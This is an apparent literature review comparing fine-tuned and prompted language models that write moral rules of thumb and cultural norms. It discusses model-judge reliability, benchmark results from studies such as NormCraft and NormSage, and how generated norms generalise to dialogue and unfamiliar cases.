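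Kappa for matching individual claims was 0.73, both between the annotators and between the annotators and the judge. This check was less independent because the annotators started from the judge's list of claims and added any that were missing.

The researchers also ran the judge twice on the same 483 answers. It repeated its coverage decision 93 percent of the time, but gave exactly the same share of matching claims only about 60 percent of the time. Averages over all the answers differed between runs by at most 1.8 percentage points. NormScore had no such repeat test, although choosing among its five grades is harder to repeat than a yes-or-no decision. It also has no baseline score from random rules. These gaps matter because NormScore and the overlap metrics differ on whether NormCraft or few-shot prompting works better on Moral Stories.

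### How far model judges agree with people

The closest evidence on judging norms comes from *The Culture Within* (2026), which tested how well two model judges could tell whether a response fits a documented cultural norm. Three annotators, who couldn't see the judges' labels, made 105 annotations of 65 responses. They agreed with the Gemma judge 85.7 percent of the time (kappa 0.72) and with the Qwen judge 86.7 percent of the time (kappa 0.73).

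In most of the disagreements, the Gemma judge rejected a response that people had accepted. When it accepted a response, people agreed 96 percent of the time. The published percentages imply that it rejected responses in 54 of the 105 comparisons, and people had accepted 13 of those. A strict judge makes every generator look worse. It can also distort a comparison between generators if one phrases valid norms in ways the judge tends to reject.

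How researchers combine human answers can make a judge look better than it is. Suppose each person independently gives the more common answer to a yes-or-no question 70 percent of the time. Two people then agree 58 percent of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). The majority of three people gives the more common answer 78 percent of the time, so a judge that behaves exactly like one more person agrees with the majority at a rate of

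0.7 × 0.784 + 0.3 × 0.216 ≈ 0.61

The model judge appears to beat people by 61 to 58 percent, although it is no better than they are. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) found that when raters disagree, comparisons with pooled human labels often make model judges seem to match or surpass people. The paper tested judges on descriptions of computer code, but the problem should be at least as serious for moral rules, where raters often disagree. A fair test would compare both the judge and individual people with the pooled labels.

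When researchers know the correct norm, they can test a model's behavior instead of relying on a judge. In *NormGym*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put models into a simulated community with a hidden, arbitrary norm, such as a rule about which door to use. A model that has learned the norm should be able to finish its task without breaking it, and the best language model did so in 55.3 percent of test episodes. Moral rules of thumb can't be tested this way because there is no hidden correct rule to check them against.

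Model judges do much worse on broader social questions. In *SocialArena* (2026), four models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose the same preference label as human experts 43 to 45 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for individual people. The models' critiques explaining those labels matched the experts' 16 to 25 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for people. Judging whether a rule is a good explanation may be closer to this task than to checking whether the rule matches a given norm.

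People and models also differ in their reasons for moral judgments. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) had people and models select the principles behind their ethical judgments, and measured overlap as the number of principles both selected divided by the number that either selected. For deontological principles, which concern duties, the overlap was only 0.235, often despite the same final judgment. A model judge could therefore agree with a person's verdict on a case but reject the person's reason for it.

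Adding more model judges may not solve this. The same study found that frontier models agreed with one another on reasons more than they agreed with people. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) reports a similar result for legal reasoning. Its three model judges ranked the experimental settings consistently but gave different absolute scores, and their consistency reflected a pattern shared by the models more than it reflected human judgment.

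Averages over many cases are more reliable than single scores. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared human and model ratings of five traits in chatbots' behavior. The correlations on individual samples ranged from 0.14 for deference to 0.60 for guardedness, and averaging each chatbot's ratings raised them substantially. A model judge may therefore be good enough to detect a large difference between two generators over a thousand stories, but unreliable for judging whether one rule explains one case.

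## Is a fine-tuned generator better than a prompted general model?

In 2020, anyone who wanted rules of thumb from a language model had to fine-tune it. In Forbes and colleagues' tests, GPT-2 XL wrote nothing resembling a rule without fine-tuning, and its adherence to attributes was 0.20, compared with 0.53 after fine-tuning.

Current general models write fluent rules on request and are good at predicting what people find acceptable. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025), models without special training had smaller errors than individual people who judged the same scenarios. Fine-tuning is therefore now justified only if it produces better rules than a good prompt does, or equally good ones more cheaply or reliably.

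### Prompting GPT-3 and checking its norms

An early method that relies on prompting comes from Fung, Charkaborty and colleagues (2022), in *NormSAGE*. They wanted to find norms in conversations, many of them from television shows, which they cut into pieces of five lines. Their system, NormSage, uses GPT-3 for three steps:

1. **Discovery.** The prompt contains the conversation and a question asking which norms it involves. An enhanced version also shows the expected structure of a norm or lists cultural topics to cover.
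2. **Correctness.** GPT-3 receives each norm on its own, answers "yes" or "no" to whether it is an acceptable social norm, and explains its answer. NormSage computes p(yes) / [p(yes) + p(no)] and discards norms that score below 0.7.
3. **Grounding.** GPT-3 decides whether the conversation follows the norm, contradicts it or has nothing to do with it. NormSage discards norms when the first two options have a combined probability below 0.6.

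Grounding keeps norms that a scene contradicts, because people often reveal a norm by breaking it. For example, NormSage finds the norm that it's important to let others speak in a scene where a Mr. Khan shouts over a man who is trying to answer him.

Crowd workers rated the norms for 100 conversations on a scale of 1 to 5 and marked the best ones, with ties allowed. The comparison included norms from generators trained on Social Chemistry and the Moral Integrity Corpus, and norms retrieved from each corpus.

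| Method | Relevance | Well-formedness | Marked best |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 XL trained on Social Chemistry | 3.1 | 3.9 | 0% |
| Retrieval from Social Chemistry | 3.8 | 4.0 | 6.2% |
| Generator trained on the Moral Integrity Corpus | 2.2 | 3.2 | 0% |
| Retrieval from the Moral Integrity Corpus | 3.3 | 3.1 | 7.1% |
| GPT-3 with a plain prompt | 3.0 | 2.8 | 25.5% |
| NormSage | 3.9 | 2.8 | 51.3% |
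| NormSage with the enhanced prompt | 4.5 | 4.5 | 70.4% |
| GPT-2 XL trained on NormSage's norms | 3.8 | 4.2 | 11.9% |

With a plain prompt, GPT-3 did not beat the fine-tuned Social Chemistry generator on average. Its norms were about as relevant and much less well-formed, though workers marked some of them best. The two checks can only remove norms, but because quality varied, removing some raised relevance from 3.0 to 3.9. The checks did not improve well-formedness, which rose only when the prompt showed GPT-3 what a norm should look like.

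The comparison puts the fine-tuned generators at a disadvantage because they were trained on short situations or single questions and replies, not television dialogue. GPT-3 is also more than a hundred times the size of GPT-2 XL. When Fung and colleagues trained GPT-2 XL on NormSage's own norms, its relevance score rose to 3.8. Much of the original gap therefore came from the training data rather than from fine-tuning itself.

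The correctness check has a weakness, because GPT-3 evaluates norms that it also generated. On 100 norms that people had labelled, a separate and much smaller model called T0pp ranked correct norms above incorrect ones with a probability of 0.92, compared with 0.85 for GPT-3. Fung and colleagues suspect that GPT-3 tends to accept wording and content that it produced. But T0pp's explanations received an average rating of only 1.0 out of 5, compared with 4.2 for GPT-3's.

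### How NormCraft trains its generator

NormCraft, by Zhang and colleagues, offers the most direct test of fine-tuning against prompting, because the same model does both. It splits the work between a generator G, which writes norms for a scenario x, and a separate responder R, which answers the user:

norms = G(x)

answer = R(x, norms)

Only the generator receives training. The responder's weights stay fixed, so one generator can serve many responders.

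Training starts from norm seeds, short statements of cultural practice from existing collections. One such seed is that people in Israel consider it respectful to remove their shoes before entering a home. Claude Sonnet 4.6 turns a seed into three scenarios. In one, nobody has acted yet, and a visitor to a friend's home in Israel notices a pile of shoes by the door and pauses. In another, the visitor might follow the norm by taking off their shoes, and in the third, they might break it by walking in with them on. The generator has to produce the same norm for all three.

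The final training set has 1,290 examples from 610 seeds. It includes all three scenarios for 340 seeds (1,020 examples) and one norm-breaking scenario for each of the other 270. In 521 of the norm-breaking examples, the target text also includes an explanation of how the conduct conflicts with the norm, and the reason for the norm if the source has one.

The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with nine billion weights, using LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. Here it added about 87 million, or one percent of the total. Training took 37 minutes on one GPU.

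### Three examples against 1,290

Zhang and colleagues compared the trained generator with the same Qwen model prompted in several ways. The few-shot prompt contained three examples. For the retrieval prompts, they collected 2,016 norms from the training data and added the three that matched most closely, either in wording or in meaning. The table gives NormScores, the model judge's ratings from 0 to 1, with ROUGE-L in the last column.

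| Generator | Held-out norms | SafeWorld | CultureBank | Moral Stories | Moral Stories, ROUGE-L |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instructions only | 0.660 | 0.478 | 0.463 | 0.798 | 0.106 |
| Reasoning first | 0.601 | 0.357 | 0.450 | 0.772 | 0.095 |
| Retrieval by words | 0.690 | 0.443 | 0.495 | 0.792 | 0.106 |
| Retrieval by meaning | 0.655 | 0.451 | 0.464 | 0.794 | 0.107 |
| Few-shot | 0.763 | 0.571 | 0.565 | 0.852 | 0.114 |
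| Fine-tuned | 0.828 | 0.586 | 0.597 | 0.831 | 0.128 |

Fine-tuning beats prompting on all three cultural tests, but putting three examples in the prompt achieves most of the same improvement. The examples close 61 percent of the gap between instructions alone and fine-tuning on the held-out norms, 76 percent on CultureBank and 86 percent on SafeWorld. Fine-tuning has its largest lead on the held-out norms, but that test favors it because Claude Sonnet wrote the scenarios and targets by the same procedure as the training data, with only the seeds changed.

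The few-shot prompt beat retrieval on every test, even though retrieval supplied norms chosen for each case and the few-shot examples for the cultural tests were the same for every query. One of those examples, about a guest in Iran who is offered more food, has little to do with most queries. The examples probably helped by showing the model what kind of statement to write, as Jurafsky and Martin's account of prompting suggests. Retrieval also had few norms to draw on, since 2,016 norms for 124 countries and regions average about 16 each.

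Part of fine-tuning's lead comes from following the output format. On the cultural tests, the generator had to return its norms in JSON, a strict format for data, and an invalid output scored zero. The BERTScores from SafeWorld give a rough idea of the effect, because invalid outputs count as zero there too. The few-shot model averaged 0.822 and the fine-tuned model 0.845. If their valid norms would have scored equally well, the few-shot model failed about 2.7 percent more often (1 − 0.822/0.845). Correcting its NormScore for this gives

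0.571 / 0.973 ≈ 0.587

The fine-tuned model scored 0.586, so formatting alone could account for its whole lead on SafeWorld. Correcting for formatting removes only about a quarter of its lead on CultureBank.

Moral Stories is the test closest to rules of thumb, and it only required the generator to write a plain sentence. The few-shot model had a NormScore of 0.852, against 0.831 for the fine-tuned model. The difference is small, about a twelfth of a grade per story on the judge's scale from 0 to 4, and Zhang and colleagues do not report a margin of error for it. Still, training on cultural norms helped less with everyday moral norms than three examples in the prompt did.

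The fine-tuned model scored higher on ROUGE-L, but this is weak evidence that its norms are better. With the same input, Emelin and colleagues' T5 reached about 0.25 on these stories, nearly twice the best score here, probably because it had learned the annotators' phrasing in training. Yet raters found only 69 percent of its norms relevant. Nobody has scored T5's norms with NormScore or had people rate Qwen's on these stories, so it is unknown how much better the newer model is.

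A capable model can also get a lower reference-based score because it writes too much. *Naturalistic measure of social norms alignment* (2026) compared models' advice on Danish social dilemmas with solutions that people had endorsed. Advice from a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model matched the solutions better than advice from larger models did. The Mistral model tended to give short, general recommendations, while the larger models gave longer advice that often had a similar intent but differed in details.

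### Whether the norms improve an answer

A norm can match a reference and still barely help the model that receives it. Zhang and colleagues tested this by giving the norms to Qwen3.5-4B, the responder. The next table shows coverage (the share of answers with at least one claim that matches the reference) and the average share of matching claims. SOCIAL is a set of 2,315 multiple-choice questions. All figures are percentages.

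| Source of norms | SafeWorld coverage | SafeWorld matching claims | CultureBank coverage | CultureBank matching claims | SOCIAL accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 52.4 | 31.7 | 81.3 | 17.2 | 94.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, instructions only | 72.7 | 43.4 | 67.7 | 18.6 | 94.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, retrieval by words | 66.3 | 40.8 | 69.6 | 21.6 | 94.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, few-shot | 74.1 | 49.3 | 74.9 | 23.7 | 94.8 |
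| Qwen3.5-9B, fine-tuned | 76.8 | 53.2 | 81.6 | 28.1 | 97.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 84.3 | 49.4 | – | – | 94.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 82.4 | 53.0 | – | – | 95.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 74.9 | 45.9 | – | – | 94.2 |

On SafeWorld, supplying norms matters far more than how the generator learned to write them. Norms from a generator that is prompted but not fine-tuned raise coverage by about 20 points, and fine-tuning adds another four. The results on CultureBank differ partly because of the scoring. CultureBank counts an invalid output from the generator as a failed answer, whereas on SafeWorld the responder answers without norms. This may be why untuned generators appear to lower coverage on CultureBank to well below the 81.3 percent that the responder reaches by itself.

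Fine-tuning the responder directly worked less well. The fine-tuned responder reached 58.8 percent coverage on SafeWorld, and its accuracy on SOCIAL fell to 83.5 percent, mainly because it no longer kept to the multiple-choice format after training on open-ended answers. But it had the highest share of matching claims on CultureBank, at 34.9 percent.

The small fine-tuned generator is competitive with much stronger commercial models. Answers written with norms from Claude Opus 5.5 included the reference norm more often, but they also made more claims that matched no reference norm. Those claims may still be true, since a reference lists only one norm or a few. On the 291 SafeWorld queries that name a country, 57.7 percent of claims matched with Haiku's norms, compared with 53.4 percent with the fine-tuned model's. The fine-tuned generator made up the difference on the other 192 queries.

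The paper describes no few-shot version of the commercial models, although adding examples to the prompt is the most obvious way to improve them. They received the same instructions as Qwen. Three examples raised the untuned Qwen model's share of matching claims on SafeWorld by six points. A similar gain would put Opus ahead of the fine-tuned generator on both SafeWorld measures.

The human ratings that validated the model judge can also be used to compare the systems. The two annotators scored four answers to each of 50 SafeWorld scenarios without knowing which system had produced each answer.

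| Source of norms | Coverage, people | Coverage, model judge | Matching claims, people | Matching claims, model judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 51.0 | 52.0 | 27.5 | 29.2 |
| None, responder fine-tuned | 55.0 | 64.0 | 36.5 | 41.6 |
| Few-shot generator | 75.0 | 80.0 | 47.6 | 47.1 |
| Fine-tuned generator | 73.0 | 70.0 | 45.8 | 43.8 |

The few-shot generator came first on both measures, but its lead is well within the margin of error. For coverage, the difference between fine-tuning and few-shot prompting is −2 points (95 percent interval −14 to +10). The model judge, like the people, preferred the few-shot generator on these 50 scenarios, but the sample is too small to settle a difference that the judge put at 2.7 points over all 483 queries. The results do confirm that norms help, since the fine-tuned generator's coverage is 22 points higher than the responder's alone (interval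 9 to 35).

### Where size replaces training

Zhang and colleagues repeated the training with five sizes of Qwen3.5, measured in billions of weights. Each cell shows the score before and after fine-tuning.

| Generator size | NormScore, held-out norms | SafeWorld coverage | SafeWorld matching claims | CultureBank coverage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | 0.406 → 0.763 | 63.1 → 63.1 | 37.4 → 41.2 | 27.6 → 76.9 |
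| 2 | 0.568 → 0.807 | 66.0 → 66.5 | 40.7 → 47.4 | 48.4 → 76.9 |
| 4 | 0.616 → 0.848 | 75.4 → 73.1 | 47.3 → 52.0 | 69.8 → 80.6 |
| 9 | 0.660 → 0.828 | 72.7 → 76.8 | 43.4 → 53.2 | 67.7 → 81.6 |
| 27 | 0.724 → 0.853 | 80.5 → 78.1 | 52.1 → 55.0 | 75.0 → 81.3 |

On held-out norms, the gain from fine-tuning shrinks from 0.357 for the smallest model to 0.129 for the largest. After training, the smallest model scores 0.763, the same as a model eleven times its size with the few-shot prompt. But its SafeWorld coverage does not improve. Fine-tuning seems to have taught it what a valid norm looks like without giving it the knowledge of other cultures that SafeWorld requires.

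The nine-billion model, which the paper uses for its main results, gains the most on SafeWorld from fine-tuning. Before training, it did worse there than the model half its size, so it had more room to improve. The untuned 27-billion model gets similar results to the fine-tuned nine-billion one, with higher coverage and a slightly lower share of matching claims. A developer who can run the larger model may not need to fine-tune a model.

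The benefit also depends on the responder's size. With norms from the same fine-tuned generator, SafeWorld coverage rose for all fourteen responders. The gain was 36.4 points for the smallest Qwen model and 13.5 for the largest. On SOCIAL, the largest Qwen model's score fell slightly, from 99.3 to 98.9 percent.

In Li and colleagues' simulated community, fine-tuning raised one model's success rate on new norms of a familiar type from 0 to 13.7 percent. The best model in their main experiments reached 55.3 percent. The two tests are not identical, but the gap suggests that using a stronger model can help more than fine-tuning a weak one.

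### Evidence from everyday moral norms

Since NormCraft learns cultural norms, its results may understate what fine-tuning on moral rules would achieve. Nguyen and colleagues come closest to testing this. They compared three models before and after training on Social Chemistry's fairness rules, asking each for a rule and a matching action in 1,819 new cases. They used GPT-5 mini to judge whether the rule was correct compared with the original and whether the action followed it. The first pair of columns below adds up their published categories.

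| Model | Correct, prompted | Correct, fine-tuned | Correct with matching action, prompted | Correct with matching action, fine-tuned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA-3.2-11B | 91.5% | 83.1% | 90.3% | 67.4% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 95.1% | 82.9% | 94.8% | 61.6% |
| Pixtral-12B | 53.8% | 65.8% | 39.0% | 25.6% |

Fine-tuned models appear to do much worse in the last two columns, mostly on the match between rule and action. A likely reason is that the training data, Social Chemistry, can pair a rule with an action that breaks it, as when "It is unacceptable to injure a person" comes with "injuring a person". The test prompt asked for an action that reflects the rule, but a model that had learned the corpus's format well would supply one that breaks it. The measure of this match is also unreliable, because GPT-5 mini and a second judge, Claude Opus 4.6, hardly agreed on it (kappa 0.25).

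In the first two columns, which are fairer, LLaMA and Qwen still lose 8 and 12 points, while Pixtral gains 12. The test favored prompting in that GPT-5 mini was told to illustrate the reference rule when it expanded the situations, so a capable model could recover the rule from the text. Social Chemistry has also been public since 2020, and the models may have seen it in pretraining. The training was light, with at most 300 steps. Nguyen and colleagues wanted to study how norms affect a model's justifications, not to build the best generator, so their results show only that a little fine-tuning can make a good model worse at this task.

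In *Diagnosing Moral Reasoning Acquisition in Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B on Social Chemistry and the Moral Integrity Corpus, but did not compare them with a prompted model. When Mistral had to name a moral foundation before writing the rule, its ROUGE-L on Social Chemistry rose from 0.213 to 0.401. The model infers the foundation from the situation it was given, so this step adds no information about the case. Without a prompted baseline, the experiment cannot show whether a general model prompted to take the same two steps would do as well.

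### Choosing between them

Fine-tuning has a clearer advantage when a user wants output that matches a particular group's labels. *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models* (2025) compared BERT, a small model trained to label moral foundations, with prompted Claude and GPT models. On a set of Reddit comments, BERT's F1 score for care was 0.71, while Claude Sonnet 4's was 0.61. BERT scored only 0.62 when it had been trained on text from elsewhere, so its advantage came mostly from learning how the Reddit dataset's annotators applied the labels. A generator that has to follow Social Chemistry's attributes could benefit in the same way.

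Prompts are easier to change than fine-tuned models but less predictable. *LoSoNA* (2026) tested whether eight models could adapt to the local norms of a group conversation in 38 scenarios. A prompt telling them to pay attention to these norms raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy by 47 points and also helped Claude Fable 5 a lot, but it did not help every model. Developers therefore have to retest a prompt after switching models.

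Formatting errors are often easy to fix. In an early NormCraft test, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrapped all 1,383 of its outputs in the markers that usually enclose computer code, and the program reading them rejected every one. Removing the markers made the outputs usable. Fine-tuning can also introduce inconsistencies. In NormCraft's training data, 521 examples ask for at most one norm but have targets with two or three items, and 19 targets mention "the seed", a term from the construction process that a user would not understand.

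Preparing the data for fine-tuning costs more than the training itself. NormCraft trained in 37 minutes on a GPU, after Claude Sonnet had written 10,146 candidate queries, along with targets and reviews. If the norms go to a separate responder, both approaches need an extra model call for every answer, and Zhang and colleagues did not measure the delay. NormSage took 8.6 seconds per conversation to find norms, at GPT-3's price of six cents per thousand tokens. For occasional use, a few-shot prompt is the sensible choice, because it needs no training data and does about as well on moral norms. Fine-tuning makes more sense when a small model has to handle many cases and every output must have the same format.

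The two options also overlap, because recent fine-tuned generators learn from prompted ones. The small GPT-2 XL in Fung and colleagues' study trained on norms from GPT-3. NormCraft's norms come from existing collections, but Claude Sonnet wrote the scenarios, adapted the norms to them and reviewed the results. When Sonnet reviewed accepted examples again, it reached the same decision 97 to 99 percent of the time, which shows consistency but could not reveal a mistaken assumption that it makes every time. Social Chemistry's generator inherited the views of crowd workers whose backgrounds are known, while a generator trained on synthetic data inherits the assumptions of its teacher model, whose background researchers cannot survey in the same way.

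## How well do generated rules fit cases unlike the training data?

Researchers usually test generators on new cases of the same kinds as those in the training data. Forbes and colleagues kept their test situations out of training, but drew the test and training situations from the same two Reddit forums, advice column and story corpus, in the same proportions. Ziems and colleagues made sure that no pair of question and reply appeared in both sets, but they had put every question to three chatbots, so a test question could still appear in training with another chatbot's reply. A model could do well on either test by adapting a rule it had learned for a very similar case.

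### Writing a new rule or copying an old one

Both teams compared their generators with retrieval, which copies a rule from the most similar training case. Forbes and colleagues used BERTScore to find that case. If the user had requested certain attributes, their program copied the rule whose attributes matched most closely. The last column shows how much copying closes the gap in relevance between a random rule and the best generator's rules.

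| Corpus | Random rule | Copied rule | Best generator | Share of the distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Social Chemistry 101 (1–3) | 1.20 | 2.00 | 2.77 | 51% |
| Moral Integrity Corpus (1–5) | 2.37 | 3.65 | 4.03 | 77% |

In Social Chemistry, every pretrained generator fitted new situations better than copying, a simple lookup, though GPT-2 Small did so by only 0.10. GPT-2 XL without pretraining, which learned only from the corpus, scored 1.35, far below copying.

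In the Moral Integrity Corpus, GPT-2 with greedy decoding matched copying at 3.64, and only beam search clearly beat copying. Copying may do so well here because the same questions appear in both the training and test sets. A rule already written about smoking marijuana will often fit another chatbot's answer to the same question. Keeping each question in only one set would show how much this matters.

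Copied text also comes with labels a person assigned. When Social Chemistry's generators chose their own attributes, raters agreed with the social judgment label more often for copied actions (0.64) than for the best generator's actions (0.55). When the researchers imposed the attributes, copying fell to 0.40, probably because the nearest situation often had no action with the requested labels, while GPT-2 XL scored 0.51. Generation is therefore most useful when a user wants a particular kind of rule.

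The ranking reversed on less familiar material. For the television scenes that Fung and colleagues used to test NormSage, rules copied from each corpus were more relevant than rules from the generator trained on that corpus. A copied rule is at least a sensible sentence that someone wrote about a related case, whereas a generator can get both the topic and the wording wrong. These generators were small by current standards, so the reversal may not hold for newer ones.

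### From short situations to chatbot replies

Ziems and colleagues tested transfer directly by having a GPT-2 model trained on Social Chemistry write rules for their chatbot exchanges, which were not in its training data.

| Source of the rule | ROUGE-L | Average length | Well-formed | Fluency | Relevance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 trained on Social Chemistry | 26.5 | 33.4 | 0.64 | 4.30 | 3.68 |
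| GPT-2 trained on the exchanges, nucleus sampling | 36.7 | 9.5 | 0.87 | 4.50 | 3.66 |
| GPT-2 trained on the exchanges, beam search | 51.6 | 8.2 | 0.89 | 4.57 | 4.03 |
| Copied rule | 33.1 | 9.7 | 0.82 | 4.57 | 3.65 |
| Random rule | 26.2 | 9.8 | 0.81 | 4.45 | 2.37 |

They conclude that dialogue poses challenges of its own, because Social Chemistry's model, when transferred to dialogue, did not outperform the models trained on dialogue. The relevance ratings hardly support this. The rules from a GPT-2 model trained on the exchanges were rated no more relevant than those from Social Chemistry's model when the GPT-2 model used nucleus sampling, the method Social Chemistry's model normally uses.

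The form of the rules did not transfer. The transferred model's outputs were more than three times as long as a normal rule, and over a third were not well-formed. An output of 33 words can contain several judgments and actions instead of one of each. The relevance score of 3.68 is probably a little too high as a result, since a rater who sees two or three rules in one output may give credit for the best of them.

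The length also makes ROUGE-L misleading. The transferred model scores about the same as a random rule, which would normally mean that its rules had nothing to do with the exchange. But suppose that the reference has 10 words. For an output of 33 words, a score of 0.265 means a shared series of about

0.265 × (33 + 10) / 2 ≈ 5.7 words

A random rule of 10 words with a score of 0.262 shares only about 2.6 words. This explains how relevant rules could score so low, but it isn't evidence that the longer output's rules are good, because longer output has more chances to match.

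Training on dialogue did not make a generator good at dialogue in general, either. On the television scenes, the generator trained on the Moral Integrity Corpus did worse than the one trained on Social Chemistry. A question and a chatbot's reply apparently differ from five lines of a television script as much as a Reddit title does. Zhang and colleagues' generator, which was trained on cultural norms, generalized better. A small responder given its norms answered 97.7 percent of SOCIAL's multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 96.2 percent for the strongest alternative, although a few-shot prompt had a slightly higher NormScore on Moral Stories.

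### What might make dialogue harder

Ziems and colleagues name four features of their corpus that could cause trouble for a model trained on short situations. One is that a reply can take a position with several parts. For example, if a chatbot's reply expresses support for its country's troops but not for the war in Iraq, the rule has to distinguish between the two.

Chatbots also break what the philosopher Paul Grice called the cooperative principle, the expectation that people's contributions will suit the purpose of a conversation. When a user asked whether all life has equal value, one chatbot replied that it would enjoy seeing the user's dog die in a fight with its own dog. Few people would say this out of nowhere, so a corpus of human anecdotes contains few similar remarks.

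In other exchanges, the reply is harmless by itself but objectionable as an answer to the question, as in the earlier example of the chatbot that loves its sister. Some questions have no good answer. If a user asks which family member the chatbot would kill if it had to, any complete answer breaks a moral rule, so a generated rule about the reply may not address the problem with the question.

These differences are real, but the researchers illustrate each with an example and don't score them separately. If the differences made dialogue much harder for a model trained on situations, its rules should have become less relevant, but they didn't. Both models may still have failed on the same difficult replies, and a sample of 200 rules for each model, mostly about ordinary exchanges, could easily hide that.

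### Do models generalise by surface likeness?

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B on both corpora in their 2025 study. They argue that when a model writes a suitable rule for a new case, it is relying on similarities in wording to its training cases rather than identifying what is morally important about the new one.

Naming a moral foundation before writing the rule nearly doubled Mistral's ROUGE-L on Social Chemistry but hardly changed Llama3's results. Since the two models are about the same size, the step probably made up for some weakness in how Mistral had learned the task. Mistral's starting score of 0.213 was low. Even a random rule scores 0.26 on the Moral Integrity Corpus, though there it has three references to match.

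Their argument starts from distributional semantics, the theory that a word's meaning can be learned from the words that usually appear around it. Language models are very good at this kind of learning, but moral judgments often depend on pragmatics, or what people convey or take for granted without saying it. Cases that deserve the same judgment can be worded in countless ways, so a model that relies on similar language would need training examples close to all of them.

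To test this, Liu and colleagues looked at the models' hidden states, the lists of numbers that a model computes as it processes a text. Their algorithm finds the training cases whose hidden states are most similar to those of the test cases, then produces a score, with 0.5 expected by chance. For rule generation, the scores ranged from 0.912 to 0.926. The score reflects how closely the handling of new cases is tied to similar training cases, so 0.92 does not mean that 92 percent of the rules were good.

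The researchers also compared the nearest training cases with those for sentiment analysis, in which a model labels a text as positive or negative. Words like "wonderful" and "awful" are often enough to determine the label. They reason that if moral tasks show the same dependence on similar examples, the models are learning both kinds of task in the same way.

The scores are good evidence that similarity matters, but they don't show that the similarity is superficial. A hidden state isn't a list of the words in a sentence. The model computes it from the whole text, using everything it learned in pretraining and fine-tuning, and it could include information about who was harmed or whether someone broke a promise. Take two invented neighbours for "Punching a friend who stole from me":

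- "Punching a friend at karate practice"
- "Slapping my brother for taking my wallet"

The karate case shares more words with the original, but the wallet case also involves theft and revenge. If the wallet case is closer to the original in the model's hidden states, then relying on the nearest training case is a sensible way to find a moral rule, much like how people reason by analogy. A high similarity score alone doesn't show which case is closer.

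The Mistral result gives this alternative some support. The model had to infer from the text which moral foundation applied to a new situation, and its rules then came much closer to the references. This suggests that the model had access to something relevant to the moral content but used it poorly without this step. The evidence is weak, however, because a model could also guess "care" from a word like "punching", and the step did little for Llama3.

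A better test would separate wording from moral content. Researchers could collect pairs of cases that share most of their words but need different rules, along with pairs that share few words but need the same rule, and check which kind of pair has more similar hidden states. Fitzgerald's edited version of Moral Stories comes closest to this test. The classifier's accuracy fell sharply when small changes in wording reversed the correct label, which favors the explanation that it relies on surface wording, at least for a classifier trained on that corpus.

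### More data or better explanations

If a model depends on training examples similar to the case it is given, more training data should help, because more new cases will resemble an example. The follow-up by Liu's group, *Pragmatic Inference for Improving Social Reasoning Generalization in Large Language Models*, tested this on a related task, naming the moral foundations of a given rule of thumb. One version of the model trained on the answers alone, with definitions of the foundations in the input. Another also trained on explanations written by a DeepSeek model, which covered what the action is, what it would lead to and why the consequences concern a given foundation. The table shows the average accuracy of Llama models with one and three billion weights.

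| Training examples | 1 billion, answers | 1 billion, explanations | 3 billion, answers | 3 billion, explanations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5,000 | 0.567 | 0.851 | 0.659 | 0.824 |
| 10,000 | 0.469 | 0.784 | 0.505 | 0.691 |
| 23,500 | 0.560 | 0.770 | 0.684 | 0.789 |

The explanations helped at every size, and more data did not reliably help either version. The researchers suggest that the additional examples may not have added many new kinds of situation. If so, the result doesn't count against the similarity account, because a model gains little from more examples of situations it has already seen many times. The result suggests that collecting more similar rules is a poor way to prepare a generator for unfamiliar cases.

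Explained steps also improved moral judgments, and the method seems the most promising for generalisation, but the researchers did not test it on rule generation. They left that task out because a situation can have several valid rules and because rules have no stable relationship to the foundations.

*MoralReason* is further evidence that training can carry over to new cases. It used reinforcement learning, which trains a model to favor answers that earn a higher reward. The reward depended on both the decision and whether the reasoning followed an assigned moral theory. In scenarios unlike the training ones, alignment with the theory rose by 0.757 for utilitarianism and 0.450 for deontology. But crowd workers' rules of thumb are harder to extend to new cases because they don't share a single principle, as a theory like utilitarianism does. The model had also probably read a lot about utilitarianism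 in pretraining.

### Norms that nobody has written about

Even an unusual moral case is rarely new to a model trained on much of the internet. To remove this advantage, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (*Reading the Room*, 2026) invented 48 norms for small communities of models. All the norms were about the form of a message. Some required a particular symbol or length, and others required a made-up word, such as "plok" in place of "therefore".

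A newcomer, run by the small model Gemma 3 4B, had to answer difficult exam questions. Two other models discussed the questions with it only if its messages followed the hidden norm, and otherwise sent "No response." The newcomer could watch the other two models talk to each other, mostly at the beginning, and then had to take part. The discussions improved its answers, so it could benefit from learning the norm.

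Newcomers given only a record of their last ten discussions mostly failed to follow the norm, even when they ran on Claude Sonnet. Wynn and colleagues therefore added a separate component that edits each message before the newcomer sends it. One version, which imitates the other models' messages without stating a rule, followed the norm 61 percent of the time on average. Another writes down the norm it has inferred and then applies it, which worked 63 percent of the time with Gemma 4 31B, but only 12 percent with GPT-5 Nano and 6 percent with Qwen3 8B. If a weaker model writes the wrong rule, the component applies that rule in every later edit.

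Differences in how often a model followed similar norms are hard to explain by difficulty. With direct imitation, Qwen followed a norm to begin with the word "gramblix" 62 percent of the time, but a norm to begin with "zorbax" only 1.6 percent of the time. The two norms differ only in the nonsense word. Compared with the similarity scores, this result fits much better with the idea that models generalise by surface patterns, because the researchers held the rule's content constant.

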